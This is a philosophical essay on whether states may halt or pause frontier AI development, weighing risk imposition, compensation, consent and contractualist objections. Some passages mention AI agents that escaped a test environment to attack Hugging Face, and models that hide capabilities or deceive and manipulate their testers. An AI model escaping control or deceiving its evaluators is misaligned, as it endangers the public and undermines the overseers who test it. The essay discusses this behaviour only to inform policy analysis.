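Most of the people whom advanced AI might kill have not agreed to that danger. If a developer exposes them to a serious risk of death, a legislature has a reason to stop the developer, whether or not the developer gains from being stopped, is compensated for it or consents to it. Similarly, police can take a car with failing brakes off the road without having to show that the driver will be better off.

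### From bad brakes to training runs

The best-known version of the underlying principle is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that the only good reason to coerce an adult is "to prevent harm to others", and that the adult's own good is never enough. He also thought people should be free to do things that affect others who give their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

Mill thought that if a man knows a bridge might collapse and wants to cross it anyway, others should let him. The case changes if he has passengers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's family. Any sensible passenger would refuse, and a driver who jumped anyway would wrong the passengers even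 if the car landed safely.

Häggström thinks a laboratory head deciding whether to release a frontier model has more reason to hold back than the driver does. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could endanger eight billion people, nobody can reliably estimate the probability, and the laboratory hasn't asked them.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) explains that someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, while someone who never checks them is negligent. Several heads of AI laboratories have spoken publicly about the danger of extinction, so if the risk they impose is unjustified, they are reckless rather than negligent.

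Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. The state may coerce people to prevent serious harm to others.
2. Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their agreement wrongs them, even if nobody gets hurt.
3. Some frontier development exposes people to such a risk.
4. Those people have not agreed, and the developer has no adequate justification for imposing the risk.
5. The state may therefore stop that development, even if the developer loses by it.

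Mill thought that harm to others does not always justify coercion. Someone who wins a competitive examination harms the losers, and society rightly allows it. A laboratory that takes customers from its rivals harms those rivals in the same way. Mill also warned that governments easily abuse the power to prevent harm, because almost anything people do could help somebody commit a crime.

California is already using a version of this argument in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". It alleges that the July attack on Hugging Face was the foreseeable result of testing models that OpenAI knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when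 Hugging Face reported the attack days later. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit calls the company a "public nuisance". Lawyers have long used that term for conduct that endangers a whole community, such as storing explosives in a town, and a court can order such conduct to stop before it causes harm.

The suit concerns one company's past conduct. Mill thought a man once convicted of violence while drunk could face special penalties for getting drunk again. A court could likewise put tighter limits on a developer whose agents have already escaped. A compute cap would also restrain developers with clean records, so its defenders have to show that the activity itself is too dangerous.

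### Why paying the victims afterwards is not enough

A developer might offer to pay for any harm it causes instead of stopping. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick explains why this may not be enough, since paying the victims does nothing for the other people who were afraid. A man who hears that someone broke an arm and won $2,000 in court might think that person lucky. But if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he would spend the month jumping at noises, and he would get nothing if the stranger left him alone.

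Nozick lists three ways society can treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person pays those who get hurt, or allow it if the person pays everyone at risk. Paying only those who get hurt works tolerably well for car accidents. Nozick suggests that even for deaths, people could benefit while alive by selling the right to the payment their estates would receive. Nobody would buy that right for human extinction, because the buyer would die too.

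Smaller catastrophes could also exceed what a company can pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI for this reason. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion, so people near a reactor already bear some risk that no company has promised to cover.

Nozick also discusses the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom in return. Nozick thought this somewhat unfair to children, who may die before they can use that freedom. Fried's suggestion fits AI even less well because, although a nurse and an AI company's chief executive endanger each other about equally when they drive, only the chief executive can train a model that might kill them both.

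### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the treaty draft, has proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which developers would pay everyone they endanger. Unlike ordinary liability insurance, it would have to pay out before the disaster, because nobody would be left afterwards to receive the money. The price would rise with the danger, so a reckless developer could not afford to operate.

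Soares presents this as a free-market idea. He argues that a factory that spreads lead dust over its neighbours should pay for the damage. He considers it a kind of theft to keep the profits of a gamble while other people bear the losses. He doubts that any existing institution could run the scheme, so he supports an international shutdown of AI development enforced by governments.

American policymakers value a life at $10 million. At that rate, a developer that imposed a 1 per cent risk of death on eight billion people would owe them $800 trillion, which is nearly seven years of the world's economic output.

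| Risk of killing everyone | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $100,000 | $800 trillion |
| 0.1 per cent | $10,000 | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 80,000 | $125 | $1 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $10 | $80 billion |

A developer with $1 trillion to spend could therefore afford to impose a risk of at most 1 in 80,000. Soares would let developers pay partly with shares in what their AI eventually earns. Those shares would be worthless if everyone died, so to cover the 1 per cent risk they would have to be worth about $808 trillion if everyone survived.

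These prices depend heavily on how one values a life. The $10 million figure is based on small risks, and most people would demand far more than ten times as much to accept a 10 per cent chance of death as a 1 per cent chance. The calculation also uses the same figure for a farmer in Malawi as for an American. If payments were proportional to income, the $800 trillion might fall to about $130 trillion, because average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of America's. But endangering poor people would then be cheaper than endangering rich ones. Neither total includes anything for people not yet born.

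Expected benefits to the people put at risk could reduce the compensation they are owed, or outweigh it. Suppose that, after allowing for the chance of disaster, the AI would bring medicine that raises a seriously ill patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points. At the same price per life, that is worth $500,000 to the patient, five times the $100,000 owed for the risk. If a healthy 20-year-old gains only 0.2 points, worth $20,000, the developer still owes her $80,000. The patient's surplus doesn't cancel that debt unless someone pays the 20-year-old.

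The developer can also take credit only for benefits that people would not have had without it. If a rival would produce the same medicine six months later, the developer has contributed six months of earlier treatment. One reply to *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), argues that the world gains relatively little when one company outpaces another, because everyone would soon have the technology anyway.

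A developer can benefit people overall and still lack their permission to endanger them. The same post describes someone who drugs a short-sighted person in an alley and performs laser eye surgery on them. The surgery succeeds, but the patient can still object that nobody asked. A developer that benefits people by endangering them has a better defence than one that only harms them, but it has still taken a choice away from them.

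### How much risk is too much

Everybody imposes some risk on others. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off events that end in a global catastrophe. Nobody should stop him from crossing, so the argument for stopping developers needs a threshold of risk above which intervention is justified.

Nozick couldn't find a threshold at which risk violates someone's rights in the idea of rights alone. One option is that an act violates a person's rights when its expected harm, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches a fixed level. But stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so the level would have to be a penny. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death reaches that level. American drivers kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year over some 3 trillion miles. By this standard, someone who drove 12,000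 miles a year around a town of 10,000 people would violate the rights of everyone in it.

Nozick suggests that a society might forbid people to play Russian roulette on strangers but permit mines and railways that carry the same risk, because they are valuable enough. That is sensible, but it means that rights can't settle the matter unless we also judge what the activity is worth. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, goes further and calls Nozick's treatment of risky acts "radically mistaken".

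Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for one product. But he doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". Aaronson, who thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers, puts his own at 2 per cent. Häggström doesn't give a number for himself, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts above 10 per cent.

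He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A legislature would therefore have to limit the total risk over some period. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that releases are safe, since people would have about an even chance of surviving 35 releases at 2 per cent each.

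Other industries have much stricter limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the aviation limit as 1 in a billion per flight-hour, and two British nuclear limits as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant each year. Britain's general approach to industrial risk uses a pair of figures like these. Regulators treat a risk above the higher figure as intolerable and one below the lower figure as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

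Suppose a regulator used the two nuclear figures as limits on each person's yearly chance of dying because of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 5 per cent chance, if progress is rapid, that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Spread evenly over 24 years, that gives the average person at least a 1 in 4,800 chance of dying each year, which is intolerable by the British standard. The 1 per cent estimate for slow progress gives at least a 1 in 24,000 chance, which a regulator might tolerate if developers were doing everything practicable to reduce it.

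This comparison is rough. Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a valve fails, while the AI figures come from surveys. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that industries set their limits in different ways and that no single method suits them all. But only a very loose limit for AI would permit a 1 per cent annual risk, which is 100 times the higher British figure.

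Consent also affects how much risk people accept. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969) that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) takes up Starr's question, "How safe is safe enough?", and argues that society has never answered it for AI, while promoters of AI have used the arms race to justify lower standards.

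In commitments made at Seoul in 2024, the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless reduced. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues find that these thresholds differ widely and have little justification. They tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm and managed a rough version for cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to do the same for biological weapons. For automated AI research, the main target of SB 27, they based their threshold on the speed of AI progress and did not estimate harm. A legislature that restricts this research therefore can't yet point to a measured risk that exceeds an agreed limit.

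### Uncertain odds and shared danger

Nobody can test a model for the chance that it will cause a catastrophe the way an inspector can test a car's brakes. Häggström would make developers prove that the risk is small. He also argues that their present tests can't prove this, because no set of tests covers every situation, a capable model may hide what it can do, and testers have to run the model before they know whether it can manipulate them. If he is right, no developer can currently meet his requirement, so it amounts to a ban.

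A fairer approach would divide the burden of proof. The state would first have to produce credible evidence of serious danger, such as models escaping from test environments or deceiving their testers. The developer would then have to show that it had brought the danger under control. Officials could not stop a project merely because they could imagine it going wrong, which was Mill's worry, but they would not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

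Developers may also reply that stopping them would achieve nothing, because others would continue. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI considers other companies' conduct when it assesses "marginal risk", and Google DeepMind states that its safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. Häggström accepts that "someone else will do it" helps explain why laboratories race, but not that it excuses them.

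Suppose three laboratories are about to train similar models, and any one of those models would create the same 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory can truthfully say that stopping it alone would not reduce the risk. But a law that stopped all three would remove the whole 10 per cent, so the excuse fails against such a law. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected a similar excuse in 1920, when it held that a railway could be liable for a fire that merged with another, even if the other fire would have destroyed the property anyway.

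The reply is stronger if a fourth laboratory lies beyond the law's reach, because the law has to benefit the people a developer endangers, even if it doesn't benefit the developer. If that laboratory would certainly build the same model, the law protects nobody, and the state can't justify it as protection. If the laboratory has an even chance of succeeding, the law still cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent.

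In other cases, each developer adds a little to a danger that is serious only in total. Nozick noted that banning every small contribution would be needlessly strict, but that someone then has to decide which ones to allow. Under SB 27, that decision depends mainly on size.

### Whether a pause abandons the people AI might save

A pause also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might have removed, such as cancer and engineered pandemics. Mill thought people could be held responsible for harm they failed to prevent, but he called this the exception and wanted more caution in forcing people to help than in stopping them from doing harm. By that standard, a developer endangers everyone by building a dangerous model but does not endanger patients by never building a medical AI that might have cured them.

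The distinction holds even when the developer means to save lives. In "Killing and Letting Die" (1985), Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to rescue five people. The driver may pass a sixth person who also needs help, but may not run over someone trapped on the road to reach the five.

Foot's driver is certain to kill someone, and the case is less clear when an action only risks killing. Ambulances speed through towns and occasionally kill pedestrians, yet hardly anyone would ban them. The danger to each pedestrian is tiny, and any of them may need an ambulance one day. But if every trip had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the town, the town would have to ban ambulances, however ill the patients were.

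When the state imposes a pause, it stops someone else from trying to rescue patients, which goes beyond failing to rescue them itself. Barnett therefore compares a legal delay to a gunman who stops a surgeon. Whether the state wrongs the patient depends on whether the rescuer had a right to go ahead. Holding back a lifeguard is normally terrible, but it is justified if he is about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. Likewise, the legislature may block a developer's rescue if frontier development is too dangerous, because the developer had no right to attempt it in that way. If the danger is acceptable, the legislature wrongs the patient as the gunman does.

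A long pause is harder to defend than a short one, because governments also have a duty to protect people from wars and pandemics. Carlsmith roughly estimates the risk from other threats to civilisation at 0.1 per cent a year. Over a 20-year pause, that adds up to about 2 per cent, which is the most risk Aaronson would accept from AI itself.

### Consent when some people refuse

Some people would gladly accept the risk from AI. A dying patient might take a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe for a chance of a cure. A hospital can give an experimental drug only to patients who volunteer, but a developer can't expose only volunteers to the risk of extinction.

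Requiring everyone's agreement would give each of eight billion people a veto. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* imagines a developer having to explain its plan to each of them in turn, with any of them allowed to shoot the person about to launch the system. The author guesses that someone would shoot before the developer reached the hundredth person, even if the system were safe, because people disagree so deeply about what the future should be.

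Häggström takes a related dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. If they don't, nobody can opt out, so it is misleading to speak of informed consent. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects on this scale. He would instead require democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk was a central issue that voters understood, and he saw nothing like this in 2025.

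Majorities sometimes approve risks that other people refuse, as when a town votes to allow a chemical plant despite objections from the people who live next to it. That is easier to accept when safety law limits the danger to each neighbour, and when the losing voters can move away or campaign to close the plant. Nobody can move away from an AI catastrophe, and no later election could reverse an extinction. If 60 per cent of humanity voted to take a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, they would be risking the lives of 3.2 billion people who had voted no or not voted.

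A majority vote would be a stronger justification if developers had reduced the risk to a level that regulators accept from nuclear power, and if the benefits reached those who had voted no. The objectors would then have much the same complaint as people who live near a reactor they opposed. But Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and at that level of risk a majority could not give developers permission on behalf of the people who refused.

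## Whether any objector could reasonably reject the rule

A patient who would die waiting for a treatment can object to a pause as firmly as other people object to the danger from AI, and a legislature cannot satisfy both. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed a way to decide whose objection should prevail. Under his view, called contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

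### Scanlon's test

To apply the test, we list the rival principles, find the person with the strongest objection to each, and compare those objections one to one. A principle fails if someone's objection to it is stronger than anyone's objection to some alternative.

People may object only on their own behalf, by pointing to a burden on their own lives or to the way a principle treats them. They cannot appeal to the total value of an outcome, and a group cannot add its objections together. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* works through Scanlon's example of a technician, Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Rescuing him means cutting off the broadcast for ten minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none of them has an objection nearly as strong as Jones's, so he must be rescued however many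 people are watching.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that the people in Scanlon's test know who they are, unlike Rawls's imagined choosers. Scanlon also asks what anyone in a given position would normally have reason to want, so a founder can't strengthen her objection by citing an unusually strong desire to win the AI race.

### Three principles and five people

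Suppose a legislature is choosing among three principles:

- **No restraint:** developers may build advanced AI as fast as they like.
- **Temporary pause:** the state may halt dangerous development until developers meet published safety conditions.
- **Indefinite ban:** the state may halt it with no condition for starting again.

Five people might object as follows.

| Person | To no restraint | To a temporary pause | To an indefinite ban |
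|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Shares the risk of catastrophe | Loses money, time and perhaps a lead | Loses the business |
| Employee | Shares the risk of catastrophe | May lose a job or the value of shares | Loses a line of work |
| Dying patient | May die even sooner | Dies before the treatment arrives | Has no hope of the treatment |
| Young person | May lose about 60 years of life | Still faces some risk when it ends | Grows old without the new medicine |
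| Someone not yet born | May never exist, or may inherit a damaged world | Faces the same dangers, at lower odds | Lives without what AI could have provided |

Contractualists compare what losses mean in each person's life, rather than their dollar value. Suppose a pause takes $1 billion off the founder's $20 billion fortune while cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 18 per cent. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes a healthy 20-year-old's gain in safety worth about $194,000. In dollars, the founder loses some 5,000 times what the 20-year-old gains. But the founder can live much as she did before on $19 billion, and the pause makes her safer too.

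An employee may have a stronger objection. An engineer in America on a work visa who loses her job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. That is a serious burden, though much less serious than an early death.

The indefinite ban is fairly easy to reject if a pause could end safely. Suppose the pause would end once the risk had fallen to 2 per cent. A young person with 60 years ahead of her would then lose an average of 1.2 years from ending it. Under the ban, a patient whom the new medicine would have given 15 extra years would lose much more, an average of 14.7 years, given the 98 per cent chance of a safe launch. A defender of the ban could reply that nobody will ever get the risk that low, or be able to tell that they have. Developers would then never meet the condition, and the pause would amount to a ban.

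Choosing between a pause and no restraint is harder, because the answer depends on when we judge the objections.

### Judging by people's prospects

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they judge a policy ex post, by what happens to people, they can justify hardly any public policy that creates risks. When millions of people drive to work, for example, one of them will eventually kill a pedestrian, whose objection to dying is stronger than anyone's objection to taking the bus. If they judge it ex ante, by people's prospects beforehand, the pedestrian can object only to a tiny chance of death, but it is unclear how this method differs from adding up costs and benefits.

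James favours the ex ante view, and so does Johann Frick in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Frick's main example involves a million children with a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. Judged ex post, the first vaccine is better, because losing the use of a leg is not as bad as dying. But a parent who thought only of her own child would choose the second. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first. Frick argues that officials who choose the second can tell every family that they did what was best for that child.

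If nobody knew who was ill, a pause could have the same justification. A one-year delay that cuts the risk from 20 to 18 per cent slightly improves the average person's chance of reaching a safe launch. But some people already know they are dying, and that average doesn't describe their chances.

A patient who will certainly die within the year without AI medicine could object to a pause. If the medicine would otherwise come at once and give her 15 more years, a pause takes away an 80 per cent chance of those years, or an average of 12 years. It gives the young person only about 1.2 years on average, so the patient's objection is ten times stronger. Even if the pause removed the whole 20 per cent risk, the young person would gain about 12 years, no more than the patient would lose.

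The result is different for patients who are less ill. A patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying during the year loses about 0.9 years on average, which is less than the young person gains. The result also depends on how high the risk is today. If it were 50 per cent, the dying patient would lose 7.5 years, and the young person would have the stronger objection as long as the pause cut the risk to below about 37 per cent.

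Ex ante comparison can also let a financial loss outweigh a risk of death. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Sophia Reibetanz, 100 people are working in a field that contains a landmine. Only one other person can disarm it, and doing so will certainly give him pneumonia. If he refuses, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker faces only a 1 per cent chance of that injury, so the other person's objection to helping is ten times stronger than any worker's objection to his refusing. The founder of a small AI company could argue the same way. If certain bankruptcy were even a twentieth as bad for her as death, it would outweigh a gain of about two percentage points in the young person's chance of survival.

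Frick accepts that his view can go too far. He imagines a miner, Jones, trapped underground, whose rescue would use up the money for making the mine safer. The safety work would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 100 other miners, saving about two lives. Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else's objection is as strong as Jones's. But if there were 1,000 other miners and about 20 lives at stake, Frick would add a principle that counts the total loss of life.

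A legislator who used Frick's further principle could defend a pause. Cutting the risk of human extinction by two percentage points would prevent 160 million deaths on average. Even if AI could save everyone who would die during a one-year delay, after allowing for the chance that the launch fails, the delay would lead to about 50 million deaths on average. But she would be telling the dying patient that other people's gains add up to more than the patient's loss, which is the kind of answer Scanlon's test was meant to replace.

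### When ignorance changes the answer

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) argues that contractualists should judge ex post. In one example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him fire either at one box of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at 25 boxes of thick glass, permanently disfiguring the people inside.

If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her, because she has by far the strongest objection. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. On a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0, disfigurement leaves someone at 9.5. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box, killing one person, and 9.52 if he fires at the others, disfiguring 25. Ex ante, it is therefore in everyone's interest to let the one person die. Rüger thinks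 that hiding who is in each box shouldn't make this acceptable, and that allowing it adds up small harms in the way contractualists set out to avoid.

A pause raises the same problem. If hospitals lost every patient's diagnosis, no patient would know that she was likely to die during the delay, and the pause might be in each person's interest as far as anyone could tell. But the same people would still die, so a legislature shouldn't be able to strengthen its case for the pause by destroying medical records.

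*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections by objective risk instead of by what anyone knows. That would deal with the missing records, because a patient's tumour threatens her whether or not a doctor has found it. The proposal is less helpful for AI, because training may already have settled whether a particular model would turn against people. The objective risk could therefore be close to zero or close to one, and nobody can currently tell which.

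Many of the patients whom a pause would harm have no diagnosis yet. If treatments took five years to reach hospitals after a launch, a one-year delay would mostly harm people who will become dangerously ill several years from now. Each of them has only a weak objection ex ante, because each is unlikely to be harmed. But one of them will die for want of a treatment that could have come in time, and ex post her objection is as strong as that of any patient already in hospital.

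### Judging by what happens to people

Some contractualists would count these future deaths at nearly full strength because they are foreseeable. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury. Officials can therefore foresee that about ten of them will be hurt, even though they can't name the victims.

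Endörfer objects that, on the ex ante view, Jeb's claim to compensation shrinks with the chance that he would be hit. If losing an arm calls for $1 million and that chance was one in a million, he would be owed a dollar. Ex post contractualists can explain why he is owed compensation for the arm he actually lost, but they have trouble explaining why air travel is permissible.

Judged this way, both a pause and no restraint lead to foreseeable deaths. A pause delays treatments, so some people die who would otherwise have lived to receive them. Without a pause, accidents and attacks will probably kill people whom another year of testing would have saved. When the strongest objections on each side are equal, Scanlon thinks the number of people affected can break the tie, as when a lifeguard can reach either five swimmers or one. Leaving aside a worldwide catastrophe, the numbers probably count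 against the pause, since disease kills far more people than AI accidents do.

A worldwide catastrophe would reverse that count, but the deaths it caused wouldn't be foreseeable in the same sense. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran describes 100 million people who each have a 0.005 per cent risk of dying from a disease. If their risks are independent, about 5,000 will die. But if either all of them die or none does, no outcome has 5,000 deaths. Instead, each of the 100 million has an objection to dying, discounted by the 99.995 per cent chance of surviving. She points out that AI going rogue is an all-or-nothing danger of this kind.

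If a pause cuts the risk of extinction by two percentage points, each of eight billion people has an objection to launching at only 2 per cent of full strength. The patient whom the pause deprives of treatment has an objection at about 80 per cent, since there is a 20 per cent chance that a launch would have killed her anyway. Hers is still the stronger when objections are compared one against one, so switching from ex ante to ex post doesn't justify a pause that makes people only slightly safer.

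Curran recognises that her reasoning can give strange results. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and the government can either protect the city or save one sick man, Donald. Her reasoning implies that it should save Donald, which almost nobody would accept. She suggests that governments can justify disaster protection as a programme. Any one project will probably save nobody, but a country that protects enough towns from enough hazards can expect to save lives eventually.

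She doubts that this works for most efforts to prevent distant catastrophes, because each effort changes the odds so little. It might work better for AI regulation, because a permanent safety law would cover many releases, and even small risks from each would add up. A contractualist may therefore find it easier to defend a standing rule for all dangerous models than a single pause for one of them.

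A larger reduction in risk also strengthens the case for a pause. Some contractualists let people combine their objections when each is comparable in seriousness to the objection on the other side. If a pause cut the risk from 50 to 10 per cent, each person's objection to not pausing would have 40 per cent of full strength, and the dying patient's objection to the pause would have 50 per cent. These seem comparable, so the objections of the eight billion people at risk would together outweigh the patients'. An objection at 2 per cent of full strength is probably too weak to combine.

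The young person has another reason to reject a rule of no restraint, one that doesn't depend on how many years of life people expect to lose. She can object that someone else is endangering her without asking, whereas nobody gave the patient her disease. Scanlon allows objections of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his suggestion that we might accept that "the positive value of saving others does not justify killing someone". The patient could answer that a pause is also something people do to her. As with Barnett's surgeon, whether her answer succeeds depends on whether the developer had a right to take the risk, so applying Scanlon's test still requires deciding which dangers a developer may impose.

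### People not yet born

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, thinks contractualists can't argue for caution on the grounds that extinction would prevent so many future lives. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, end civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two count in Scanlon's test, because those burdens would fall on living people.

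Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption, which they also find in Frick's work, that merely possible people have no claims. But giving them claims raises a difficulty. Either a pause or a launch that went well might lead to a larger population in 2200. If everyone who might have been born could object to not being born, every policy would face countless objections from people whom some other policy would have created.

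People who will actually exist are easier to include. If developers build a power plant that will leak radiation in a century, we can ask whether the people living nearby then could reasonably object, even though they can't bargain with us now. The same applies to an AI system that leaves later generations under permanent surveillance.

A pause would change who is born, because it would alter where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A woman born under that surveillance in 2090 would probably never have existed if her great-grandparents had lived through a pause. If her life is still worth living, she can't easily say that the pause would have been better for her. In her doctoral thesis, *What we owe to future people*, Finneron-Burns argues that contractualism avoids this difficulty. One way is to use Scanlon's general positions. Whoever is alive in 2090 will have reason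 to want freedom, so we can consider the objection of a person in that position without knowing who she will be.

Curran grants future people the same kinds of objections as living people but still finds those objections weak. Someone deciding today can rarely improve a particular far-future person's prospects by more than a tiny amount, and under Scanlon's test the huge number of such people doesn't make their objections stronger. Rethink Priorities similarly argues that contractualists giving to charity should buy mosquito nets to protect people from malaria before they try to prevent extinction.

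A law that binds every frontier developer, however, might reduce the risk of extinction by several percentage points, while one donation barely changes it. Curran also assumes that the size of the future population is fixed, so her argument doesn't cover the loss of everyone who would have been born. Contractualists who follow Finneron-Burns can't count that loss directly, but they can count the objections of living people, including children who will be alive in 2100.

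### What reasons a legislature may give

Scanlon's test is about right and wrong in general. Political philosophers have a narrower standard for coercive laws, called public justification, under which a law must be justifiable to the people it binds from their own points of view.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and the meaning of life, and that this disagreement is reasonable. When the state coerces them on fundamental matters, it should therefore rely on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens who oppose a law should still be able to see that its supporters are offering reasons of this kind.

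"An accident could kill your children" meets Rawls's standard, but "only God may create minds" and "humanity's destiny is to build its successor" do not. A pause would fail the standard if its only justification were religious, and so would a refusal to pause if its only justification were that AI deserves to inherit the earth.

Estimates of the danger are harder to rely on. Rawls allowed legislators to rely on the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial", and few questions in AI policy are more controversial than the chance of extinction. A strict reading would stop officials from using any estimate of that chance. But they could cite facts that both sides accept, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face and the wide range of expert opinion. Those facts may justify a short waiting period, but they are weaker support for a halt lasting decades, which would require much more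 confidence about what would happen without it.

Rawls meant his standard mainly for constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, so a 60-day waiting period might not need to meet it, though a ban on a whole field of research is more likely to.

### A ranking of five options

Gerald Gaus set a more demanding standard in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). People may accept a rule for entirely different reasons, drawing on their own values, including religious ones. But the rule fails if even one member of the public, reasoning well, has sufficient reason to prefer no rule on the subject.

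Suppose four people rank five options, with 1 as the best. The rankings are invented.

| Option | Founder | Employee | Patient | Young person | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent compute cap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 60-day waiting period | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| No rule | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | – |
| One-year pause | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Indefinite ban | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | No |

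The founder likes the cap best because it restrains her rivals and she has plenty of customers to serve with the remaining compute. She would accept a waiting period, but would rather have no rule than a pause or a ban. The patient prefers the waiting period because hospitals could use each new model immediately. The cap and the waiting period remain options because all four people prefer either of them to no rule.

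The young person's favourite, the one-year pause, fails because the founder and the patient both prefer no rule to a pause. The founder's objection alone would have been enough. The test doesn't choose between the two surviving rules, but Gaus thought a society could settle that kind of choice by a fair procedure such as a vote. Here the waiting period would win by three to one.

Bluffing doesn't help anyone in this test, because the test depends on what people have good reason to prefer, not on what they say. An honest sceptic is a greater problem. Suppose we add a laboratory head who sincerely puts the risk at 1 per cent. If she doesn't want her rivals restrained, she may rank having no rule first. Both surviving rules would then fail, leaving everyone with the option the young person likes least.

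In "Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State" (2010), Gaus argued that his standard favours smaller government, because people who strongly dislike coercion will prefer no law to a highly intrusive one.

### Whether a company can object

The table has separate columns for a founder and an employee, but none for their company, because Scanlon and Gaus both compare the reasons of individual people, and people at the same laboratory can disagree. In this example, the employee would prefer a one-year pause to no rule, while the founder would not.

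Leaving the company out makes the objections smaller. Suppose a pause cuts the value of a $1 trillion company by 5 per cent, or $50 billion. A founder who owns 2 per cent loses $1 billion, and someone with $500 of the company's shares in their pension loses $25. No one person loses $50 billion, so under Scanlon's test nobody can object to a loss of that size. Shareholders can't combine their losses against a young person whose life is at risk if World Cup viewers can't combine their annoyance against Jones.

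Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company can be an agent in its own right. It can form judgements that differ from those of its members, respond to reasons and be responsible for what it does. On that view, a regulator can sensibly give reasons to Google as well as to the people who work there. But List and Pettit also hold that the rights of groups should depend on the interests of individuals.

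Companies should still get a hearing. A laboratory has better information than its shareholders about the burdens a compute cap would impose, and it can represent thousands of people who would never organise themselves. For similar practical reasons, courts let companies sue. A laboratory owned by a charity may have no shareholders, but its staff and the patients it hoped to help could still have serious objections.

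### Why "no rule" gets the benefit of the doubt

Gaus's test allows one reasonable objector to defeat a new law but gives nobody a way to defeat the absence of one. Critics reply that this protects the status quo. The young person considers having no rule the worst option and has as much reason to object to it as the founder has to object to a pause, but only the founder's objection has any effect.

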